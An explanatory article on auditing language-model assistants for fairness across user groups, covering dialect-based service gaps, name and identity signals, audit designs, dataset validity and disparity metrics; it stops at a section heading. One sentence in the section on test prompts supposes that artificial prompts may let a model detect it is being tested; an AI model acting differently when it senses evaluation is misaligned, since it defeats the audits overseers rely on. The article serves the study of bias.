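# Fairness auditing of language-model assistants across user groups

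## What a fairness audit of an assistant compares

A fairness audit of a language-model assistant tests whether users get equally good answers, whatever their gender, race, language, education or experience with AI. "Assistant" here means a language model trained to answer users in conversation, together with any memory, search or instructions that the product adds. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants, as is the shopping helper in a retailer's app. The auditor collects answers for different groups of users and looks for disparities, which are measured differences between groups in the quality, content or availability of those answers.

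In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, about washing a jacket while on the jacket's product page. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave the fabric and the care instructions. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it gave links to other jackets. The second wording leaves out the verb "to be", as African American English and Singaporean English allow. Across product questions of this kind, Rufus responded incorrectly to 6 of 108 prompts that kept the verb (6%) and 25 of 36 that dropped it (69%). A shopper who gets such a response has to rephrase the question or give up. The researchers entered all the prompts themselves and used a rule-based program to produce the dialect wording, so the result shows how Rufus handled dialect text, not how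 it served actual shoppers.

### Fairness toward the user

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of how ChatGPT answers users with different names, defines first-person fairness as fairness toward the person taking part in the chat. Much of the earlier research dealt with third-person fairness, toward people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants and defendants. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) is a recent study of third-person fairness. It changes a call-centre worker's name and pronouns and checks whether a language model grades the worker differently.

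An auditor of a system that screens résumés can count how many people it accepts from each group. Rules such as equal acceptance rates don't apply to an assistant that helps someone write a résumé, because its output is text. Fairness to the user and fairness to the people being evaluated can overlap. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user called Lakisha asks ChatGPT for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the answer affects Emily as well as Lakisha.

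Rufus's failure with the jacket is a quality-of-service harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy drawn from computing research, uses that term for cases where a system underperforms for certain groups, along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race. The people affected may feel shut out or lose the benefit of the service. They may also, as *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes, have to put in extra effort to make a model work as well for them as it does for others.

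Stereotyping is a different harm from lower quality, and it can occur in good answers. One real request in the OpenAI study asked for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT suggests classroom activities to a user named Ashley and circuits to one named Anthony, both lists may be accurate and complete, but the choice between them still follows a stereotype about women and men. An audit has to check for quality and stereotypes separately, because either check can miss what the other finds.

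Some differences do no evident harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows ChatGPT greeting Jack with "Hey" and Jill with "Hi". People disagree about whether an assistant should vary its answers by demographic group at all. Eloundou and colleagues present the argument for ignoring names, which are unreliable guides to gender or race, and the argument that adjusting to the likely user might serve people better on average. Their study concentrates on differences in quality and on harmful stereotypes, where concern is easiest to justify.

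### How developers build an assistant, and where a gap can enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of building an assistant. Developers first collect and clean a large body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the sources for GPT-5.6, a model family from July 2026, as public internet pages, material from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. If a group writes little online, the model has little text from that group to learn from. Filtering can make the shortage worse. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which filters for harmful content disproportionately flagged, and so removed, text by or about minorities.

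A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. It often keeps a common spelling as one token and splits a rarer one into several. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a study of where dialect gaps appear in this process, gives the example of "building", which may be one token while "buildin'" is split into three.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in this text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Yang gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English and measured their prediction error on each version. The average error was about 0.56 nats (natural-log units of information) per token higher for the African American Vernacular English version, which means the models typically gave the actual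 next token about 1.75 times as much probability when the problem was in Standard American English.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Usually, the model first learns to imitate good replies to sample requests, with both supplied by people or, increasingly, by other models. If nearly all the sample requests are in fluent standard English, the model gets little practice with anything else. This could plausibly cause a disparity, though Yang's experiments did not isolate its effect.

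Preference data come next. People or models compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score new answers. The reward model therefore learns the raters' tastes. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models. More recently, Yang gave ten reward models the same problems in standard English and African American Language, with the same correct answer attached to both versions. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently, which a model judging only content would not do. Pooled over the ten models, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, but logic and planning problems scored higher in African American Language. All of these effects were small.

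In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the assistant's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any group preference in the scores can therefore pass into the assistant. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check of correctness, which removes the raters' taste from that part of the training. Reinforcement learning can also reduce bias. Eloundou and colleagues found roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping after it than before.

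Finally, developers join the model to other components, such as a chat window, a memory, web search, and filters that block some requests or answers. Rufus combines a language model with a component that searches Amazon's catalogue and customer reviews. When the verb was missing, Rufus ran a product search instead of answering. An outsider who can only type questions cannot tell whether the model misread the sentence or another part of the product misrouted it.

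Even researchers with full access to a model have trouble finding the source of a gap. Yang tested the tokeniser by making nine models process the problems one character at a time, so that words were not split unevenly. The gap in correct answers between the two dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, though it should have narrowed if the tokeniser had caused it. The cause therefore lies at least partly in what the models learned during training, but Yang trained no models and could not tell at which stage they learned it.

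### Why one pair of answers proves little

At each step in generating a reply, an assistant's model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, usually with some randomness. The same user can therefore ask the same question twice and get different answers. This makes a bias a difference between the distributions of answers that two user groups receive, and an auditor has to estimate it from samples.

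The "ece" request shows how a single comparison can mislead. With one of the two names, Ashley or Anthony, in ChatGPT's memory, the answers split 95 to 5 between the two meanings of the abbreviation. With the other name, they split 52 to 48. An auditor who compared only one answer for each name would miss this difference about half the time, because both answers would use the same meaning.

An auditor can just as easily see a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose the name has no effect, and both names produce classroom projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. A quarter of random pairs will still give the woman a classroom project and the man an engineering project, and another quarter will give the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the second rate from the first and count only the difference. Besides the random sampling of answers, they list two other sources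 of chance, which are the auditor's choice of names for each group and inconsistent grading.

A finding about one prompt may also not hold when the wording changes slightly. When the OpenAI team changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects", the difference between Ashley and Anthony disappeared, and both names got the same 95 to 5 split. Audits therefore need many prompts as well as many answers to each.

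The number of times an auditor needs to repeat each question depends on the product. Rufus gave the same reply whenever Harvey and colleagues repeated a question, so they asked each question once. Other systems are less consistent. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) ran its tests several times and found variation in stereotyped answers that a single run does not reveal. None of the models it tested combined strong fairness with stable behaviour.

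### Which users, and which differences

Audits divide users in three main ways, the most familiar of which is by demographic group (gender, race, age, nationality, disability). For most requests, the content of a good answer doesn't depend on these traits, so an auditor can keep the request fixed, change a name or a stated identity, and attribute any consistent difference in the answers to that change.

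When an audit compares languages or dialects, the wording of the request marks the user's group, and the assistant must interpret that wording before it can answer. The performance gap between languages is well established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists equal performance in languages with much less digital presence than English among the things that most experts agree current systems cannot achieve.

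Education and experience with AI are harder to handle, because people who differ in these respects also ask for different things. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after adjustment for the task, the model, the type of use and the country. However, Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had stopped using it were not counted. If longer-term users do better because they write clearer requests, the assistant may be treating equal requests equally while newcomers still get less from it. Length of experience is not among the social categories in the harm taxonomy, so an auditor who includes it is taking a wider view of who is owed equal service.

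Auditors also differ in what they compare. Accuracy is the obvious starting point, followed by completeness, since a correct answer can leave out useful information. In the OpenAI study, a model graded answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and the researchers assessed refusals separately.

Comparing refusals across groups now reveals little when the requests are ordinary. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both old models by then, on 30 career questions, each asked under eight stated identities that combined age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more, with words like "might" and "could", when the user was a younger man, and Llama's answers sounded more positive for some identities than for others. The study collected one answer per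 question and identity, so the evidence rests on averages over 30 questions. It is also debatable whether hedging makes advice worse, since "you might consider" sounds weaker than "you should" but may be more honest for a career decision.

Reading level is just as ambiguous. In the January 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tends to match that of the user's input. A simpler answer may be one the reader can use, or it may leave out something they need.

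If a dialect needs more tokens to express the same meaning, it takes longer to process and costs more where developers charge by the token. The difference is slight for English dialects. Yang measured about 7 extra tokens per 100 words in tweets in African American Vernacular English, and found that Indian and Singaporean English used fewer tokens than standard English.

### The stages of an audit

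The framework of Harvey and colleagues starts with choosing a chatbot and ends with evaluating its responses. An audit meant to lead to a repair needs further steps, and the full sequence is given below.

1. Choose the groups. The choice should follow from who uses the product; for a tutoring assistant in American schools, that means dialects that American pupils speak.
2. Signal them. The auditor needs a group signal, meaning anything that tells the assistant, openly or indirectly, which group a user may belong to: a name in memory, a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", or the dialect of the request.
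3. Collect answers. In a counterfactual audit the auditor sends the same request several times and changes only the group signal. In an observational audit the auditor compares the answers that real users received to their own requests. The counterfactual method works best on the opening message of a chat, because a different first answer would have led the user to write a different second message.
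4. Grade them. What counts as good depends on the product: a shopping assistant that declines to answer directly has failed, while a tutor that declines to hand over the solution may be doing its job.
5. Compute the disparities, either as gaps between groups or as the score of the group that the assistant serves least well.
6. Test whether each gap is larger than chance would produce, given how much the answers vary when nothing about the user changes.
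7. Trace the causes. One method that Harvey and colleagues suggest is to build a copy of the chatbot and change its components one at a time.
8. Correct the problem, by changing the training data, the training process, the model's internals or the finished answers.
9. Measure again, on new prompts as well as the old ones. A repair can close the gap on the measure it was designed for and leave other gaps open, as Yang's tokeniser experiment suggests, or it can close the gap by making answers worse for the group that had been getting good ones.

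## How an audit tells the assistant who is asking

After choosing which groups to compare, an auditor has to indicate to the assistant which group the user belongs to. Auditors have used names, statements of identity, short biographies, dialect, writing style and real people's accounts. Each of these also conveys other information, so a difference in the answers may be caused by something the auditor didn't mean to test.

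### Names

Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT a user's name in two ways, through memory and through custom instructions. Memory keeps facts from earlier chats, most often the user's name. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had the name in about 15% of chats. Custom instructions are a box where users can describe themselves, and the researchers entered profiles there such as "My name is Ashley." ChatGPT receives such a profile with a standing message that it has no bearing on 99% of requests. The team's measurements of stereotyping through the two routes had a correlation of 0.97.

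An auditor can attach the name Jennifer and then Joshua to the same real message without changing the request. For gender, Eloundou and colleagues used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in American births since 1960, each given to one gender at least 98% of the time. They also dropped the few requests that revealed the user's gender or race, since these could contradict the assigned name.

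Race is harder to signal with a name. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that a name may also suggest education, income and citizenship. If an assistant explains a contract more simply to Lakisha than to Todd, it may be reacting to race or to a guess about schooling. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* points out that some names give no clear signal. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of names as stand-ins for gender and race, adds an ethical objection. Three of its authors are trans and have names that the usual inference methods probably cannot classify. A name audit therefore leaves out people whose names are not typical of their group.

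Models often miss the signal too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several group signals over 14.8 million prompts. When asked to guess the race of users with typically Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for between 9% and 36% of prompts, depending on the list of names. An audit that finds no racial difference by name may have used names from which the model seldom inferred race.

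### Stated identities and biographies

The most direct method is to state the user's identity in a sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, put "I am" and one of 18 identities, such as "senior citizen", before test questions and left the questions unchanged. Most models recognise an identity stated this way. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 recognised a user described as Black more than 99% of the time, while the smaller OLMo 2 did so 65% of the time.

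People seldom tell an assistant their age or gender. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and used a language model to sort 1.24 million messages by what they disclosed. About a third contained something personal. Of those, 1.5% gave the user's age and 0.3% the user's gender, or roughly one in 200 and one in 1,000 of all messages. An assistant's memory can retain a single statement for months, so the share of chats affected could be larger.

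If a user states her gender before asking about tax, an assistant may assume it is relevant to the question. Eloundou and colleagues made the statement less conspicuous by pairing it with an ordinary fact, as in "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." They compared the answers with those for a profile that mentioned only Canada. Across 12 tasks, the stereotype ratings were lower than those for names but closely correlated with them (0.98). Models may have learned to be careful when users state their gender, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

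A biography can include details that a name cannot convey, such as education or command of English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed matched user profiles before factual questions, varying the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) adapts their design to real questions from an eating-disorder forum, which the assistant receives either alone or after a short biography. The biographies follow a template that varies gender, race, body-mass index and vulnerability to eating disorders. The template matters because a freely written biography would add other details, such as a job, tastes and a way of talking, any of which might change the answer.

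Few users are likely to open with a biography, but they do mention biographical details. Messages about work or education made up a quarter of the personal messages that Zaman and Garimella found, or about 9% of all messages. An assistant with memory could assemble something like a biography from such details.

### Dialect and writing style

Dialect changes the wording of the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, turned "I have had unexplained weight loss" into "I done had unexplained weight loss". Harvey and colleagues observe that every conversation with a chatbot is in some dialect, even if the user never mentions an identity. Dialect is therefore a constant signal, but not of race alone, because many Black Americans do not speak African American English and some of its speakers are not Black. It is also unclear how dialect speakers write to an assistant.

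When an audit signals a user's group through dialect, the auditor can at best hold the meaning constant while grammar, formality and reading level change. The assistant may then treat the user differently without recognising any group. In a test of three models, OLMo 2 never inferred that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two.

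Writing style raises the same difficulty. Harvey and colleagues made their test questions less formal by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. For a school tutor, they suggest adding the mistakes that pupils at different reading levels make. If the answers get worse after such changes, an auditor cannot tell whether the cause is what the assistant inferred about the user or a misreading of the question. Both causes lead to quality-of-service harms, but they need different fixes.

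The style and topics of a long chat history can suggest a user's group even when the user never names it. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages that openly stated this information and asked Llama 3.3 to guess each user's gender from the rest. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it attributed technical questions to men. If an assistant makes the same guess while answering, a woman who asks about Linux will be treated as a man. An audit that sorts users by their reported gender would then underestimate how much the assistant's guess affects its answers. However, the experiment does not show that assistants guess gender unprompted, because Llama was told to do so.

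### Different signals, different verdicts

Auditors have usually picked one signal of a user's group, such as a name, and treated the result as a finding about the whole group. Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different signals give the same result, using questions about health, salaries and legal rights whose correct answers did not depend on race or gender. They measured how far each signal moved the answers from those given with no signal, then compared these shifts across signals. The shifts were almost the same for different lists of Black names (a correlation of 0.99) and fairly similar for names and stated identities (0.84). African American English agreed much less with the other signals (0.49).

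The direction of the bias also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users fared better than White users under one signal and worse under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. A disagreement this large is hard to dismiss, even though the majority may be wrong and the answers were only "yes", "no" or a number.

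Part of the explanation is that prompts with different types of signal also differ in reading level. The type of signal accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level, which in turn predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that real users give and reporting the result for each. An auditor who tests only names and finds no gap has learned little about whether the assistant treats racial groups differently.

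### Why auditors replay only the first message

Suppose Anthony asks ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece", gets a list of circuits and replies, "Which one needs the fewest parts?" An auditor then replays the chat under the name Ashley, and ChatGPT suggests classroom activities. Anthony's question no longer makes sense, and the auditor cannot know what a real Ashley would have written instead. Eloundou and colleagues therefore used only the first message of each chat.

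The restriction hides any harm that builds up over a conversation, such as the extra messages a user needs to clear up a misunderstanding. An auditor can get around it by writing the whole conversation in advance. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of dialogues in which the assistant's turns are identical. Each of the user's turns contains a hint of identity, such as a food or a hobby, in one version and neutral filler in the other. An auditor can compare how a model continues from each. Because the model did not produce the earlier answers, the test cannot detect unequal treatment in them.

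Tonneau and colleagues instead placed real past conversations, from people whose race and gender they knew, before a new question. These conversations are more natural, but they also differ in length and topic. Models inferred from them that a user was Black in under 2% of cases.

### Counterfactual and observational audits

A counterfactual audit isolates the signal's effect, but it cannot show what happens when groups ask for different things or write differently, a limitation that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge in their study of names. An observational audit includes those differences. The auditor inserts no signal and instead learns each user's group from a survey or an account record.

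Group and task then vary together, which complicates the audit. In an invented example, an assistant correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, whoever asks.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 of 80 correct | 12 of 20 correct | 84 of 100 correct |
| Group B | 36 of 40 correct | 36 of 60 correct | 72 of 100 correct |

An observational audit finds a gap of 12 percentage points between the two groups' error rates, and a counterfactual audit finds none. Both results are correct. The assistant treats the same question the same way whichever group asks it, but people in group B still get more wrong answers.

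When user groups bring different tasks, overall accuracy can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 90% of group A's easy questions and 60% of its hard ones, but only 80% and 50% of group B's. If group A asks 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones, it gets 72 correct answers. If group B asks 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, it gets 77. Group B appears to be better served, even though the assistant is less accurate for group B on both kinds of question.

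Auditors can compare the groups within each level of difficulty, much as Anthropic adjusted for the task when it compared newer and longer-term users of Claude. This works only if they can judge difficulty separately from wording. If a grader marks group B's requests as hard because they are short and vague, the adjustment will remove part of the disparity the audit was meant to find.

Some designs combine the two approaches. In a survey for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), people pasted a set prompt into their own ChatGPT accounts and could also share their stored memories and custom instructions. Everyone made the same request, but from an account with a real history, so anything in those histories could explain a difference in answers between groups. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) pairs controlled experiments with sessions in which participants built a personal website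 using their own accounts, memory included. Sessions like these, followed by interviews, are close to ordinary use but hard to run with many people.

### Matching a text in two dialects

A counterfactual audit of dialect needs two versions of a text that differ only in dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset meant to provide such pairs, the AAVE/SAE Paired Dataset, and concluded that auditors should not use it for this purpose. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had created the pairs by "translating" tweets into Standard American English. The tweets came from a collection that researchers had classified as African American English based on vocabulary and location. Hofmann and colleagues had used the pairs to test language models, which linked the African American English versions to more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality.

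Besides changing the dialect, the workers were told to spell out acronyms, use proper punctuation and leave out emoticons, which made the standard version more formal. They were also supposed to leave swear words alone, apart from one racial slur, but often did not. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation. One worker turned a tweet telling men to "die real slow" into a mild remark about pain tolerance that ended with "What do you think?"

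Swearing matters because toxic prompts tend to draw toxic responses from language models. A model could therefore react badly to the original tweet and well to the translation without any bias against the dialect. Harvey and colleagues call this a problem of substantive validity, meaning that the dataset does not measure what the auditor wants to measure. They do not estimate how much of the earlier result it explains, so the finding of dialect prejudice may well hold. Deleting the pairs with missing swear words would not be enough to fix the problem, because the instructions made the translations more formal throughout. Harvey and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison with a separate set of tweets, which the researchers behind the original collection had classified as not being in African American English. Those tweets are probably about as informal as the ones that were translated.

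There are three main alternatives, and each has its own faults.

Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based program that rewrites standard English with grammatical features documented in other dialects. It is cheap to run and works on any English request, but it changes little vocabulary. It also changes some dialects more than others, because its source lists 76 features for Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian ones changed so much that the researchers discarded them and tried again. A smaller gap for Chicano English could therefore mean only that the program had changed those prompts less. Harvey and colleagues warn against using a language model for the conversion, since models exaggerate dialect features. Tonneau and colleagues used one but had a native speaker check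 its output.

An audit can have speakers of a dialect rewrite its prompts. For a dataset called ReDial, speakers of African American English rewrote about 1,200 reasoning problems. Speakers know the dialect's vocabulary as well as its grammar, and their rewriting leaves the problem itself unchanged. But someone rewriting a puzzle on request may write differently from someone who needs help, and hiring speakers is slow and expensive. Harvey and colleagues regard prompts that speakers write themselves, for the product under audit, as the gold standard.

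**Texts first written in the dialect.** *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses 17,479 real tweets, which Google's Gemini translated into standard English and back. The researchers compared each original with its back-translation to catch changes in meaning. Three native speakers also judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples, and all three agreed on 91% of them. The paper argues that artificial dialect text understates the effects on models. However, if Gemini makes a tweet more formal and then informal again, comparing the original with the back-translation will not reveal the change, so the confounder that Harvey and colleagues found could return.

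### Test prompts and real use

Another weakness of tweets is that nobody wrote them to get help from an assistant. Some dialect tests go further from ordinary use by asking a model to choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty for a tweet's author. Harvey and colleagues accept such scenarios in research on a model's associations but not in product audits, where they recommend requests that fit the product, such as the sample questions its owner publishes.

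Eloundou and colleagues measured how different the two kinds of prompt can be. They mixed 18,900 prompts from a well-known test of decisions about people, such as loan approvals, with the same number of real ChatGPT requests. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used a standard algorithm to divide the prompts into two clusters without giving it their sources. The clusters matched the two sources at least 99.7% of the time. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result from one kind of prompt applies to the other, although the separation doesn't prove that biases differ between the two settings. Artificial prompts may also let a model detect that it is being tested.

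Even a realistic prompt can give a misleading result if auditors don't send it the way users do. Researchers often send prompts through an API, a connection for software, because typing thousands of them into a chat window is impractical. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and answers were more consistent across repeated tests. If the API improves results equally for every group, the comparison between groups still holds, but an auditor has to check this by running a sample of the prompts through the product itself. The check matters most when the audit puts the user's name in the assistant's memory, because OpenAI's researchers say that the API cannot perfectly reproduce how ChatGPT's memory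 works.

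## Disparity metrics for open-ended answers

After grading the answers, an auditor has to calculate a number from the grades that measures the gap between groups. The best-known formulas come from research on systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. They apply to an assistant only where its behaviour is also yes-or-no.

### Formulas for yes-or-no outcomes

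Suppose a bank's software makes a decision D about each applicant, where D = 1 means that the bank grants the loan. Y = 1 means that the applicant would in fact repay, and G is the applicant's group. Demographic parity holds when the bank grants loans to the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

There are two standard objections to this criterion, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out. A bank could pick its borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. And if one group really does repay more often, a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would fail. Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalised odds instead:

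P(D = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The bank must now approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, and the same share of bad ones. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for good borrowers (y = 1).

Calibration within groups concerns systems that give a probability score S instead of a decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

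If the software gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying, then 70% of them should repay, whichever group they belong to.

An assistant's refusals fit these formulas well. Let D = 1 mean that the assistant refuses and Y = 1 that the request is harmful. Demographic parity then requires the same overall refusal rate for every group. Equalised odds requires the assistant to refuse the same share of harmful requests from each group and the same share of harmless ones, so someone has to label every request as harmful or harmless.

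Fairness metrics can also be applied to the correctness of answers. Most questions are scored only as right or wrong, so demographic parity amounts to equal accuracy across groups. Some questions, such as "Should I see a doctor about this?", have a yes-or-no answer. Equalised odds is useful for these because two groups can get equally many wrong answers while one mostly gets false reassurance and the other needless alarm.

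Equalised odds and calibration both require a true outcome Y, and calibration also requires the assistant to state how sure it is. A cover letter or a bedtime story has no true outcome, so neither metric applies. An auditor can still apply demographic parity to a feature of the text, such as whether the story's hero is a girl.

### Why the criteria conflict

In most cases, no system can satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* for a version of equalised odds that applies to scores. Under this version, the average score must be the same in both groups among people with Y = 1, and also among people with Y = 0. A system can meet both conditions and be calibrated only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with Y = 1) or if prediction is perfect.

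A short calculation shows why. Take an assistant that states a confidence with every answer, and let p be the share of a group's answers that are correct. Let x be the average confidence in wrong answers and y the average confidence in correct ones. If the assistant is calibrated, its average confidence over all answers equals p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same, so p must be the same too. The only exception is an assistant that has 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one.

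Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time for group A and 70% for group B, is calibrated for both, and averages 95% confidence on its correct answers in each group. Its wrong answers must then average 45% confidence for group A and about 12% for group B. Group A gets fewer wrong answers, but they sound far more certain. Allowing small tolerances doesn't remove the problem, because Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

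Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related conflict for decisions. Her starting point was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, because the following equation ties the quantities together:

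FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who were rated high-risk. PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that proved correct, FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed, and p is the base rate of reoffending. In the data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

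The same arithmetic applies to refusals. In this invented example, each group sends 1,000 requests.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 180 | 20 | 2.5% (20 of 800) |
| Group B | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1.1% (10 of 900) |

The assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests from each group, and 90% of its refusals for each group are justified. But it refuses harmless requests from group A more than twice as often as those from the other group.

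The conflict over refusals does not arise in a counterfactual audit, because the share of harmful requests is the same for both groups. It can arise in an observational audit, where the shares may differ. For stated confidence, the conflict can arise in either design, because the base rate is the assistant's accuracy, which can differ between groups. But a developer can raise that accuracy for the worse-served group, whereas the developers of COMPAS could not set the rate of reoffending.

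### Gaps, ratios and personalization bias

For free text, the auditor first gives each answer a score, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, or a mark for completeness, and then averages the scores for each group. Suppose three groups get accuracies of 90%, 84% and 78%. The auditor could summarise them in any of these ways:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 90 − 78 | 12 points |
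| Personalization bias (average distance from the mean) | (6 + 0 + 6) / 3 | 4 points |
| Personalization bias (root-mean-square version) | √((36 + 0 + 36) / 3) | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy ratio | 78 / 90 | 0.87 |
| Error ratio | 22 / 10 | 2.2 |
| Worst-group score | lowest of the three | 78% |

All six results are correct, but they leave very different impressions. A developer could report that groups deviate from the average by only 4 points, while a critic could report that one group gets more than twice as many wrong answers as another.

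The two ratios fall on different sides of a familiar legal threshold. Hardt and his co-authors describe an "80% rule", under which a group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 0.8 of the other group's. An accuracy ratio of 0.87 would pass. Applying the same rule to errors, by dividing the smaller error rate by the larger, gives 0.45, which would fail. When accuracy is high, small gaps in accuracy can also produce large error ratios. Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.7% give an error ratio of 3, although the worse-served group gets only two more wrong answers per thousand. A reader therefore needs the scores as well as the ratio.

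Ratios make little sense for scores on a scale from 1 to 5 because they depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 4.5 and 3.9 have a ratio of 0.87. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the scores would be 3.5 and 2.9 and the ratio would be 0.83, even though the answers were the same. The difference would still be 0.6.

Personalization bias appears twice in the table because researchers have used two formulas under one name. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, introduced the term for the way a model's performance changes when it knows who the user is. They square each group's distance from the mean, average the squares and take the root. They can also combine accuracy and safety in one figure, with safety measured as the share of unsafe prompts that a model does not answer. Zhang and colleagues, who put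 18 stated identities before test questions, adopted the name but averaged the plain distances:

PB = (1/n) Σ |s_i − mean|

Here n is the number of groups and s_i is the score of group i. On a hard multiple-choice test, their results ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 to 4.48 for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Vijjini and his co-authors reported a range of 1.63 to 4.76 for older open models. The two ranges are not directly comparable because they come from different formulas, tests and sets of identities.

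With many groups, personalization bias can be small even when one group fares badly. If 17 groups have an accuracy of 90% and one has 78%, the bias is 1.3 points when calculated as the mean absolute deviation and 2.7 as the root-mean-square deviation, while the largest gap between groups is 12. Squaring gives the outlier more weight, but not enough to make it obvious.

Both versions measure distance from the average of the groups, not from the service a user gets without stating an identity. Vijjini and colleagues found that Mixtral became markedly less accurate whichever identity the user stated, yet personalization bias would have been zero if accuracy had fallen equally for every identity. An auditor can detect such a decline by also asking the questions with no identity stated.

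A developer can reduce the gap to zero by lowering the better-served groups' scores, but this doesn't improve the worst-group score. Readers can't tell from a worst-group score of 78% whether the other groups score 79% or 99%, so it is most useful alongside the gap.

### A score for stereotyped pairs

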